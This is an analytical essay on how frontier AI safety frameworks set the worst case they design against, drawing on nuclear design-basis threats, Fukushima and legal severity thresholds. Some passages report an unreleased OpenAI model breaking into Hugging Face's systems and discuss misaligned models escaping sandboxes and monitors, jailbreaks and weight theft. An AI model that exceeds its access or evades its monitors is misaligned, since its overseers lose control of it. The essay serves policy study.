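# How frontier safety frameworks choose the worst case they design against

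## What frontier safety frameworks are and what a worst case consists of

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out when its most capable models need stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced AI capabilities at a given time. Safeguards limit harm from a model. Some act on the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as classifiers (smaller models that screen what users type and what the model answers), monitoring, limits on access, and security for the machines that store the model. In most frameworks, the developer sets a capability threshold, which is a description of the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. The developer then tests new models against that threshold and promises to have certain protections ready once a model reaches it.

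The research nonprofit METR first proposed frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Twenty companies had promised to write one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All twelve companies describe protections for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight say when they would halt development.

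Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Companies tend to respond to these laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May, but kept its older voluntary document as the foundation. The voluntary documents are therefore still the place to look for how a developer thinks about the worst its models could do. Four of them matter most here: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

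| Developer | Framework | Version, December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (rewrite under way) | April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | April 8, 2026 |

These versions go out of date quickly. Anthropic has issued nine since 2023, five of them in 2026, and its policy page, updated on December 2, still lists 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's text is the oldest of the four and the most likely to change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite in August, and in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Version 3.1 is the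 last one listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still follows that version's capability levels. There is less information about Meta's version. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) establishes the April date, and the company promises a review at least once a year.

### Why a developer has to pick a worst case

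Safeguards cost money and slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its internal controls after one unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

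Safeguards can also make models less useful. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that when Google announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September, it gave access only to a small group and not to the general public. The problem is worse in biology, where dangerous and valuable knowledge overlap. OpenAI describes a single biological capability that unlocks "discoveries and cures" and also lowers the barriers to making weapons. A classifier strict enough to stop every would-be poisoner will also stop many vaccine researchers. Anthropic therefore exempts trusted users from some of its classifiers, which helps the researchers but means that the exemptions must be guarded too.

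Even a developer willing to accept all of this could not achieve complete protection. Attackers will keep looking for new jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the developer cannot test for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic says it can give no guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers." The companies therefore set themselves relative standards. OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google wants each measure to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation."

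An engineer cannot say whether a classifier is sufficient without some idea of who will attack it, how hard they will try, and what happens if they succeed. The bounding case describes all three. It is the worst case that the safeguards have to withstand, similar to what nuclear engineers call a design basis. A developer that never writes down its bounding case still has one, because its safeguards will hold up to some point and fail beyond it. Writing the case down lets outsiders argue about where that point should be.

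### Three routes to harm

The frameworks distinguish three ways in which a model could come to do great damage.

The most familiar case is misuse through the product. A person opens an account or pays for API access, then gets the model to help with an attack. The developer still runs the model, so it can refuse or screen requests, log use and ban accounts.

Another route is theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, strip out the trained refusals and leave the classifiers behind. Nothing that protects the product helps any longer, and the only defense is to have prevented the theft. (A developer that publishes its weights, as Meta has often done, gives this line of defense up by choice. Google's rules allow for that where it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.)

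In the remaining route, the model itself does the harm, without an attacker. This is usually called misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Passwords and bans offer little protection, since the model may already be working inside the company with legitimate access to its code.

All four developers recognize these routes, but they sort them differently. OpenAI's appendix of safeguards has one heading each for malicious users, a misaligned model and security controls. Google groups the use of deployed models with the use of stolen ones, defining misuse as harm done by people with "deployed or exfiltrated models," and treats misalignment in a separate chapter. Meta sorts by outcome, and its three areas are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and "loss of control." The last is new, since Meta's framework covered only the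 other two when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025.

Some cases don't fit this division. An employee who misuses an internal version of the model uses neither the product nor stolen weights, and Anthropic considers malicious insiders only at its highest threshold, where AI automates research. The routes can also overlap. OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitors that confine it, which would also weaken the company's ability to track every other risk.

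### The four choices

To choose a worst case to design against, a developer has to decide four things: the harm, the cause (a type of attacker or the model itself), what the AI must be able to do, and what to leave out. Meta connects the first three by starting from a catastrophic outcome and working back to "threat scenarios" that could produce it. It distinguishes state from non-state actors and skilled from unskilled ones, then identifies which abilities would make each scenario possible. Google does much the same in fewer steps. It looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one.

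Much of the choice of worst case is made by excluding risks, though exclusions get less attention. OpenAI applies its full set of thresholds and safeguards to a capability only if the risk passes five tests. There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines by numbers of casualties or dollars. It must be "net new," meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each test is reasonable on its own, but together they exclude a lot, including any harm that builds up slowly and that society can repair along the way, however large it grows, and any harm that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list, for capabilities that do not meet the tests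 but deserve research.

The first row of the table in Anthropic's policy illustrates all four choices. The table's three columns list a capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what it recommends that the whole industry do. The first row's threshold, for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

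The harm is an attack with weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages." The policy doesn't specify a number of deaths. In a footnote elsewhere, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for things like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." A few graduates with a known nerve agent could do dreadful harm without destabilizing any global system, so the chemical half of the row would cover almost nothing if "catastrophic" were read that strictly. The row probably uses the word more loosely. The second row, on novel weapons, does indicate a scale, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

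The people who cause the harm in this row are individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The third column describes them as "individual users and relatively small teams," and Anthropic considers both ways they could use the model, through the product and through stolen weights. The recommended precautions, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates, guard only against *opportunistic* theft. A separate row further down covers a model acting on its own.

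The capability is uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the AI than without it. The help must cover the whole job, from getting hold of the weapon to using it, so a model that explained one step well and failed at the rest might stay below the threshold. Anthropic's first row also gives no baseline for "significantly", because it does not say what the graduate would otherwise be using. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever runs the tests, particularly as the ordinary alternatives to any one model keep improving.

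The row's title and the neighboring rows make some exclusions clear. Novel weapons and well-funded teams belong to the second row. Radiological and nuclear weapons are absent, although the corresponding threshold in version 2.2, which METR reproduces, included them. Anthropic's ordinary usage rules cover smaller attacks. Other exclusions depend on the wording of the recommendation. It says users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe, which leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway and slight increases in the odds of one. The safeguards should be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking," so a jailbreak that works once, or only for a short time, is compatible with the standard. That is probably the only honest standard available, given how jailbreaks work, but it assumes that making one of these weapons takes many sessions of help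 over a long period. If a single good answer were enough, the safeguards could meet the standard and still fail to prevent an attack.

In rough outline, the worst case is a small group with ordinary scientific training that gets sustained help from the model with a known chemical or biological agent, either through the product or with weights it had an easy chance to steal, and carries out a mass attack. Anthropic's protections against this case, which it calls ASL-3, are classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, vetting of exempted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and a number of security controls.

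### Imaginable, plausible, designed against

The worst case a framework designs against is less severe than the worst case anyone can imagine. One can picture a pathogen that kills everybody, designed by a model working for a hostile state or for itself, and then picture something worse. The list of imaginable cases never ends, so no safeguard could be tested against all of them.

The worst *plausible* case is narrower, because someone has to be able to trace how it would come about. OpenAI's test requires an identifiable causal path, and Google's term "foreseeable" sets a similar limit. Anthropic's second row describes a plausible case well beyond its first. In that case, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs uses the model in place of a world-class specialist and develops a new agent on the scale of COVID-19.

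The worst case *designed against* can be narrower still, as the same row shows. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that would leave even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, at about the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Its plan for itself falls short of that recommendation, with protections "at least as strong as" those in the first row, spread over more kinds of use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide column unilaterally.

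People who disagree about a bounding case may disagree about which imaginable cases are plausible or about which plausible cases to design against. The first is a question of evidence, which biologists or security experts can in principle settle. The second is a decision about cost, competition and how much risk to accept, which expertise in biology does not settle. OpenAI's framework handles this second decision differently. When OpenAI published version 2, it had not specified adequate safeguards for its highest thresholds, which it calls Critical, and its rule for that situation was to halt further development until it had.

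## How engineers set a design basis and change it after failures

People who build dams, bridges and power plants also have to choose a worst case, and nuclear engineers have recorded their choices in more detail than most. A design basis is the set of events and loads that a structure or plant must be designed to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, defines design bases in section 50.2 of its rules as the functions that each part of a plant must perform and the values that engineers chose as "reference bounds for design," such as a water level or a degree of ground shaking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that publishes nuclear safety standards, uses the term for the conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits.

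A *design basis accident* is a hypothetical accident, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, that a plant must withstand without releasing more radioactive material than fixed limits allow. Designers add margin by making pessimistic assumptions, such as that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment. A *design basis threat* is the security equivalent. In its answers to common questions, the NRC calls it a general description of the "attributes of potential adversaries" that a plant's protection must defend against with high assurance. NRC rules have included one since 1979.

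An event worse than the design basis, or different in kind, is a *beyond-design-basis event*. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the NRC uses the term for events that designers did not fully evaluate because they thought them so unlikely. The term therefore reflects the designers' decision, and an event can be beyond the design basis without being rare. Designers may still plan for such events. Under the IAEA's category of "design extension conditions," a plant must cope with a worse accident, but the analysis can use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions.

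### Natural hazards and return periods

Floods, earthquakes and storms recur, so engineers can estimate how often one of a given size will happen. They usually express this as a return period, T, the average number of years between events at least that large. The chance of such an event in any single year is 1/T, and the chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − 1/T)^n. The probability of at least one such event during the life of a structure is whatever remains:

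P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A building that stands for 50 years on land protected only up to the 100-year flood has a little over a 39% chance of facing a flood at least that large, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605. A nuclear plant that runs for 60 years with a 10,000-year event as its design basis has about a 0.6% chance of facing an event at least that severe.

That looks comfortable for one plant, but less so for an industry. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 103 operating commercial reactors at 65 sites in the United States. If every site had a 10,000-year flood as its design basis, and floods at different sites were independent, there would be about a 32% chance of such a flood at one or more sites within 60 years.

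The formula does not determine T. The American flood insurance program uses 100 years, while western Europe's nuclear regulators aim for at least 10,000. The commission that redesigned Dutch coastal defenses after the 1953 flood weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent, and arrived at roughly 10,000 years for the most densely populated stretch of coast. This was an explicit decision about how much to spend on safety, which engineers could inform but not make on technical grounds alone.

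The result is also only as accurate as the estimate of T. A century of river gauge readings is too short to establish the size of the 10,000-year flood, so engineers extrapolate from the record or look for older evidence, such as sand that ancient waves left inland. The formula assumes the odds stay the same from year to year, but climate change can alter them.

Another approach does not use return periods. A *probable maximum flood* is the flood that would result from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions reasonably possible in a region. Engineers take the heaviest storms on record nearby, increase their moisture to about the physical limit, and calculate how the water would run down the valley. A *maximum credible earthquake* is the largest that a known fault seems able to produce. These methods use physics to set a limit where the historical record is too short to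 provide one, and they are common for large dams, whose failure could flood a town. But "reasonably possible" and "credible" leave a good deal to judgment, and an event with no stated probability is hard to compare with other risks. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies recommended redefining the rainfall behind these floods as an amount with an extremely low annual probability, which is equivalent to a very long return period.

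### Describing an attacker

This arithmetic doesn't work for attackers, who strike when they are ready and study the defenses first. If a plant doubles the guard at its front gate, attackers are likely to choose another route, whereas a higher sea wall has no effect on the next tsunami. No one can give a return period for an assault on an American reactor, either. GAO found that terrorist attacks had mostly happened abroad and that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was very limited. A design basis threat therefore describes what attackers can do but not how often they will attack.

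The American design basis threat takes up about a page of the Code of Federal Regulations, in section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, of the rules on physical protection of nuclear material. It covers theft of material for a weapon and, for power reactors, sabotage that would release radiation. The sabotage threat begins with "a determined violent external assault" by a force that can attack as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, or as separate individuals. The attackers have military training and skills, are "willing to kill or be killed," and know which equipment to target. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents.

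The attackers may also have help from inside the plant. Passive help means giving information, while active help could mean disabling alarms or joining the fight. The attackers can arrive by land or water and coordinate their assault with a truck or boat bomb. "An internal threat" is a separate item, and the last item is "a cyber attack," without further detail.

The public text omits the number of attackers and the bomb size, which are in secret companion documents that only people with a clearance and a need to know can read. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that produced most of the current wording, allows the agency to update the secret documents without changing the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the public text. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The NRC replied that the secret documents are only guidance and that the public text contains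 every legal requirement. The NRC may be right about the law, but the public can debate only the kind of attacker a plant should face, not the number, which is probably the more important variable.

In the same rule, the NRC wrote that it does not intend the threat to represent "'worst case' scenarios or all conceivable attacks," since there is no limit to the attacks people can conceive of. Its staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. To set the group size, they analyzed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the result with known assaults on protected sites and with terrorist training manuals. According to GAO, analysts screen each proposed weapon or tactic by asking who has used it, how often, how easy it is to buy, whether the target had security like a reactor's, and whether the attack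 happened in a stable country or in a civil war. The staff use these statistics to establish what attackers have been able to do, not to estimate how likely an attack is.

### What the threat leaves out

Section 50.13 of the NRC's rules, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts plant owners from designing against such attacks. This exclusion is older than the design basis threat itself. The agency adopted it in 1967, amid concern that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, to leave defense against foreign armies to the US military. The exclusion is still in force, and the NRC's March 2026 rules for advanced reactors repeat it in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Attacks and destructive acts*.

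The wording covers an enemy "whether a foreign government or other person," which leaves unclear whether a terrorist group counts. Industry representatives argued in 2003 that defending against certain weapons was the government's responsibility because those weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. The NRC did not use the provision to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda. In 2007 it said that the design basis threat concerns an attacker's abilities, not nationality or sponsorship, so a force stronger than that threat is beyond the design basis whether or not it is an enemy of the state.

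The other limit is what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Reactor guards are civilians, and the law restricts their weapons and tactics. The NRC therefore considers it unreasonable to set a threat that guards could meet only with weapons they are not allowed to have. A plant must keep attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radiation. The commissioners made clear in 2003 that it need not "defeat" them, which might require offensive tactics that are illegal for private guards.

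This is an unusual way to set a bound because it starts from the defender's strength. The height of flood wall a company can reasonably afford is no guide to how high floods will rise. The NRC's limit makes sense only if someone else is ready to handle stronger attacks, and the agency describes the defense of nuclear plants as a responsibility shared with the military, the police and other federal agencies. It expects the guards to keep fighting a stronger force "with a graded reduction in effectiveness."

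### Testing by mock attack

The NRC has tested plants since 1991 with force-on-force exercises, in which a professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach a "target set," the smallest group of equipment whose loss would cause a release. GAO reported that a typical inspection had three mock attacks over three days. The team can use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat, so the exercise does not test whether that threat is realistic. By 2006, the NRC had approved an optional harder exercise for plants that clearly won the first two. Plants simulated their calls to the police, but the exercises did not directly test whether outside help would arrive in time.

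After September 11, 2001, the NRC began inspecting each site every three years instead of every eight. It had inspected 20 of the 65 sites by November 2005. GAO's investigators watched three inspections and judged one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable." In another case, a leak about the planned scenario may have improved the guards' performance. Three inspections are a small sample, but they show that the exercises can find weaknesses in a plant whose security plan the NRC has already approved, and that defenders' advance knowledge can make the results unreliable.

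The NRC is now giving up part of this role. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which plant owners will run them and the agency will observe. The NRC will still choose the target but will stop labeling results "effective" or "ineffective." Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that owners know their plants better and that dropping the labels would let both sides focus on learning. Both points are plausible, but an owner who helps plan the breach has an interest in the result, and without a label it will be harder for anyone to say that a plant has failed.

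A broader proposal followed in June. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would still require plants to protect against the design basis threat, but it would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and let owners rely partly on the police or other outside forces or, with the commission's approval, rely on them entirely. Plants would be exempt from most physical security rules if they could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release above a set radiation dose, even if no guards or operators responded. The agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

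The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that police have other priorities and may arrive late. It also says the new dose standard would allow attacks with worse releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage, though owners would not be obliged to comply that way. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

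### The threat after September 11

According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, the design basis threat of the 1990s was one team of three attackers with a single passive insider. It rested on the belief that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy. The journal adds that officials did not expect terrorists to be willing to die, although the NRC maintains that it had assumed they would be since its first design basis threat. The main change in those years was the NRC's addition of a vehicle bomb, after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and an intruder's drive into a nuclear plant, both in 1993.

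After 19 men hijacked four aircraft on September 11, 2001, the NRC changed what it required plants to prepare for. In February 2002 it ordered them to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion, and in January 2003 it sent a draft of a new design basis threat to plant owners, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected to several parts of the draft. GAO later compared these objections with what the NRC's threat analysts recommended and what the commissioners decided.

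| Element | Industry's objection | Analysts' final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None in GAO's account | Raise it to the range of most known terrorist cells | Agreed |
| Vehicle bomb | Large bombs unlikely; some sites too small for the barriers | Larger than before, but cut to the size the industry proposed | Agreed |
| Weapons | Too costly to defend against; typical of an enemy of the state | Drop several, keep others | Removed two more |
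| Active insider | No cost-effective defense | Keep | Kept, but let plants lower the odds by screening staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | None in GAO's account | Set a limit that allows for speed of movement | Lowered the limit |

The orders went out on April 29, 2003. Plants had a year to submit new security plans and until October 29, 2004 to carry them out. They hired guards, built barriers and moved vehicle checks farther from the reactor. By the industry's count, all the security improvements after September 11 cost over $1.2 billion.

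In July 2004 a citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to raise the design basis threat to the level of the September 11 attacks, plus a margin. In August 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the threat by a formal rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and attacks from the air. The NRC published a proposal that November and received 919 comments. The final rule came out on March 19, 2007 and took effect a month later. It largely turned the 2003 orders into regulation and added cyberattack.

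Several commenters wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, as on September 11. The NRC answered that federal agencies disagreed about how to count the attacks. The government's terrorism report for 2001 treated them as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated them as one act by four teams. Under the first reading, the largest group had five men. The NRC's analysts also reasoned that a bigger cell was more likely to be detected before it could strike, and that several cells would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this, but noted how little anyone knew.

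The largest dispute was over aircraft attacks. About 820 of the comments asked the NRC to consider "beamhenges" (rings of steel beams and cables around a plant that would break up an incoming jet) or something similar. The agency refused, arguing that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons and that a power company cannot be the one to decide to use them. It left active defense to the armed forces and the aviation authorities, and pointed to reinforced cockpit doors and other measures that make a hijacking less likely.

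But a power company could build a beamhenge, which is not a weapon. For passive protection, the NRC relied on its orders about fires and explosions and on engineering studies of a limited number of plants. The studies found a low likelihood that a crash would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The NRC still ordered further protective measures in June 2006. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of air attack, and the NRC separately required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. Owners and designers therefore had to plan for the consequences of a crash, even though the design basis threat never included aircraft.

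### Whether cost set the bound

GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined," but criticized it for having the same analysts judge the intelligence and collect the industry's objections, including estimates of what each measure would cost. Defending against one disputed weapon would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially and up to $2 million a year afterward. The analysts then dropped several weapons that the industry opposed. GAO said this made it appear that the design basis threat reflected what the industry found "reasonable and feasible to defend against" rather than what terrorists could do. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, spoke more bluntly of the industry's "inappropriate influence" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*.

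The NRC replied that its analysts had changed their advice after further work on the intelligence and on whether the defenses were reasonable. In the 2007 rule, it went further and denied that cost defined the threat at all, saying it had followed a 1987 court ruling that bars it from considering economic factors when deciding what protection is adequate. It acknowledged that cost could be a factor in the guidance documents, when the agency compares ways of meeting a requirement.

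The record doesn't fully support either side. The analysts kept the active insider despite the industry's objections, along with one weapon that terrorists had commonly used since the 1970s, so they did not simply do what the industry wanted. But the commissioners then removed that weapon, and they asked staff to study the cost of defending against one of the two weapons they had removed. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because he thought defending against it was affordable, so cost probably did play a role.

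The closest comparison is the Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threat for comparable facilities. It drew on similar intelligence, but its list included weapons that the NRC's did not. This shows that the intelligence alone did not determine the NRC's shorter list, but it does not prove that the NRC bent to the industry, since the department may have been more cautious than it needed to be.

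GAO recommended that the NRC separate its analysts from the industry and write down criteria for what a private force can reasonably defend against. The NRC did separate its analysts. According to a later GAO update, they now give senior managers their assessment before anyone asks for outside comments, and a different branch does the first evaluation of those comments. NRC officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. They would, but without criteria, outsiders could not tell how much cost had influenced the commissioners' decisions.

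### Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 meters, the height that waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 meters in 2002, after Japan's society of civil engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, and to 6.1 meters in 2009. In 2008, its engineers had already estimated a wave of up to 15.7 meters in a trial calculation based on a government assessment of where great earthquakes could strike. TEPCO asked the engineering society to study the matter further and did not build defenses for a wave of that size.

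On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that hit the plant. NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues* gives the wave's height as 45 feet (nearly 14 meters). The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. Water entered the buildings and flooded the emergency generators and electrical panels, and without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

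The design basis had nearly doubled since the 1960s but was still less than half the height of the tsunami that hit the plant. Both revisions improved the method, but the estimate still rested on too short a history. The Onagawa plant, farther up the coast and closer to the earthquake, was hit by a wave of about 13 meters and shut down safely. Its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea, partly because of a tsunami in the year 869. The plants fared differently because of the bound each company had chosen decades earlier.

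TEPCO also failed to plan for events beyond its design basis. Portable pumps and generators on high ground might have kept the reactors cool even after the sea flooded the plant. American regulators took up this lesson first. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for beyond-design-basis events and to install reliable gauges in its spent fuel pools. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned those orders into a permanent rule, section 50.155. The rule requires plants to maintain the resources and procedures to cool the core and the fuel pool and to preserve the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It also includes a 2002 requirement, adopted in response to September 11, to plan for large fires and explosions.

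The new rule does not depend on predicting the cause, because an operator who can restore cooling after losing all normal power is better off whether a wave, an aircraft or something unforeseen caused the loss.

The NRC staff's draft of December 2016 would also have required plants to deal with present-day estimates of floods and earthquakes, many of them worse than those used in the original designs. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners approved the final version 3–2 on January 24, 2019. The majority had removed the requirement to use present-day estimates, along with one for drills, as NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* confirms. UCS's *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) criticized the rule for letting plants continue to rely on hazards "estimated using now-obsolete information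 and methodologies."

The majority preferred to handle the new estimates plant by plant, in a separate process already under way. This was defensible, since the hazards differ greatly between sites and some plants had ample margin. But as a result, section 50.155 requires a plant to protect its emergency equipment only against natural events as severe as those in its original design basis. A flood well above that level could in principle disable both the plant and its emergency equipment.

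### Features that matter for a comparison

A few features of this practice apply well beyond reactors. One is that the bound is written down and a specific person or body has the authority to set it. In the American security case, a five-member commission votes on the bound and records its members' reasons. At Fukushima, it was much less clear who had that authority. TEPCO proposed the tsunami height, an engineering society whose committee included many people from the power companies supplied the method, and the regulator did not insist on designing for a larger wave. When the 15.7-meter figure appeared, nobody outside the company could force a decision on it.

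An exclusion also specifies who will handle the excluded threat. The NRC does this for aircraft and foreign armies, but only loosely. It told commenters in 2007 that a fixed line between the owner's duties and the government's was "neither possible nor desirable," and it cannot order the military to defend a plant. It can, however, rehearse with other agencies. In March 2006 it held an exercise on an aircraft attack with the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the military's Northern Command to settle who would do what. Without such arrangements, an exclusion leaves an unacknowledged gap in protection.

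Testing defenses against the design basis matters more when the threat is human. Engineers can check a sea wall with calculations and a model in a wave tank, because water behaves the same way in the model as at the coast. A guard force that looks sufficient on paper may still lose to attackers who find an unexpected way in, so the NRC pays people to look for such weaknesses.

Finally, somebody must have a duty to reconsider the bound before it fails. The NRC does this routinely for attackers. Its analysts have reviewed the threat since 1979, and according to GAO they reported to the commissioners twice a year and recommended changes. But the NRC added the vehicle bomb and issued its 2003 orders only after attacks, and when the commissioners approved the 2003 threat, they said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. The duty is weaker for natural hazards.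 The NRC's staff track new findings about floods and earthquakes, but the flood level in a plant's license stays as the designers set it unless the agency orders a change.

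## How much harm counts as the worst case

Designers of a nuclear plant know they have to prevent a release of radiation above a fixed limit. AI models could do damage in many unrelated ways, so developers and legislators first have to decide how much damage is enough to matter. A severity threshold is the least harm that a framework or law covers. Current thresholds range from about 50 deaths to a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and several contain no number.

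### The figures and the wording

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The September 11 attacks would meet the first test. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, would fall far short of the second, since the White House estimated its cost at about $10 billion.

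California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended version follows California's definition.

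The gap between OpenAI's and California's thresholds is wider for money than for casualties. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for money. Dividing each money threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives an implied value per death or grave injury of $100 million for OpenAI and $20 million for California. American safety regulators typically value a prevented death at around $13 million. It is therefore especially hard for purely financial harm, such as losses from cyberattacks or fraud, to qualify as severe under OpenAI's definition.

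The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for harm. It defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. Companies that adopt this language don't necessarily make it more precise. One developer's framework, which METR (2025) reproduces in a comparison of versions, refers only to "large-scale harm" to much the same things.

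Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe harm" either. Its misuse thresholds refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so this wording could in principle include many moderate attacks as well as one enormous one.

Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its general test is that an outcome would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, but some of the listed outcomes are milder. The cyber outcomes require "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss," and Meta's examples include holding one company to ransom or stealing its most important intellectual property. One of the biological and chemical outcomes is the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For loss of control, Meta lists failures of the mechanisms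 that let people direct or shut down a model, without measuring harm, reasoning that most routes to catastrophe involve one of these failures.

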